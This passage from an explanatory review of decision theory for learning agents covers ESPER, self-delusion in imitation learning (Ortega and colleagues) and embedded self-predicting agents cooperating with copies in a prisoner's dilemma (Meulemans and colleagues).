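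The proposed solution, ESPER, sorts the records into groups that reflect what the agent did but not how lucky it was, then labels each record with its group's average reward. In our example, the gambles are labeled 1 and the safe choices 5, so asking for the highest label produces the safe choice. On tasks where the best possible average score is 1, ESPER raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling example, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

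### Mistaking oneself for the expert

A program that imitates an expert can also draw false conclusions from its own acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. But the program isn't told where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as if the expert had made it, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in whichever box it picked, although the true probability is 0.5.

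The researchers also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the program starts by playing machine 3 and counts this as an expert's choice. Machine 3 then becomes six times as likely to be the best as any other machine. A loss divides that ratio by three, which still leaves machine 3 twice as likely as any other, so the program continues to favor it. In one run of twenty rounds, the program played machine 3 nineteen times, although machine 1 was the best.

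Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the program's acts as interventions, so the program learns from the loss but not from having chosen the machine. In all three runs with this method, the program ended up playing mostly machine 1. The method goes further than the causal theory of Everitt and colleagues because it also stops past acts from counting as evidence.

The same problem can affect a language model, which continues a text that includes its own earlier words. The researchers imagine a fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, is told that the menu is tacos, and later announces cheeseburgers again. Its first announcement is still in the text, and the model can mistake it for information from someone who knew the menu. Training can prevent this if the program acts for itself and an expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. The researchers considered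 the problem unsolved in general when the program has only recordings of an expert to learn from. It matters less when the program can observe most of what the expert knew.

They also count choosing a goal as an act. A program that conditions on reaching its goal can therefore become falsely confident about a hidden fact, such as where the prize is, just as the gambling program behaved as if it would be lucky.

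An evidential theorist can explain the prize example without interventions. The expert's choice indicates where the prize is because the expert knew, but the program chose at random, so its choice indicates nothing. This explanation and the one that uses interventions both give a chance of 0.5. They lead to different choices only when an agent's own acts indicate something that it can't influence.

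### Agents that predict themselves

Agents that run the same program may be in that position. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that uses a single model to predict both its observations and its own acts. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole *universe*, including the agent itself. When the agent acts, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, and so may also update its beliefs about other agents.

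The agent chooses its actions using the action-evidential rule from Everitt and colleagues. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using this rule: it makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions.

The main example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of the agent. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that is certain its copy will make the same move expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The copy doesn't have to be perfect. If x is the probability that the other agent cooperates given that this one does, and y is the probability that it cooperates given that this one defects, then cooperating is worth 2x and defecting is worth 3y + (1 − y) = 1 + 2y.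 Cooperating is better whenever x exceeds y by more than 0.5.

This result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent starts out treating its own policy and its surroundings as independent, it behaves like an ordinary agent that models only its surroundings. They argue that the agent shouldn't treat the two as independent, because a universe with similar agents takes less information to describe, and simpler hypotheses should get higher probabilities.

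They also prove that the agent's predictions will almost surely approach the truth if its initial beliefs give the true universe some probability. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent, whose behavior depends on those same beliefs. Adding the agent's behavior to the list of hypotheses may change that behavior, and the new behavior may not be on the list. They construct idealized agents that avoid this problem.

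Even then, the guarantee covers only what follows the acts the agent takes. An agent that always cooperates gets no evidence about what would happen if it defected. The proof therefore shows that such agents come close to doing what is best *by their own beliefs*. Showing that this is also best given how similar the agents really are requires further conditions.

In this game, by contrast, the learners that Bell and colleagues studied can settle only on defecting if their opponent follows the same policy but makes its random choices separately. When two such agents explore, one sometimes defects while the other cooperates, so they can learn from their records that defecting earns 1 more whatever the other does. If the copies always make the same move, their records contain only rewards of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Causal and evidential agents could agree about those records and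 still choose differently. The evidential agent would cooperate because cooperation has always come with a reward of 2. The causal agent would defect because it believes that its move doesn't affect its copy's.
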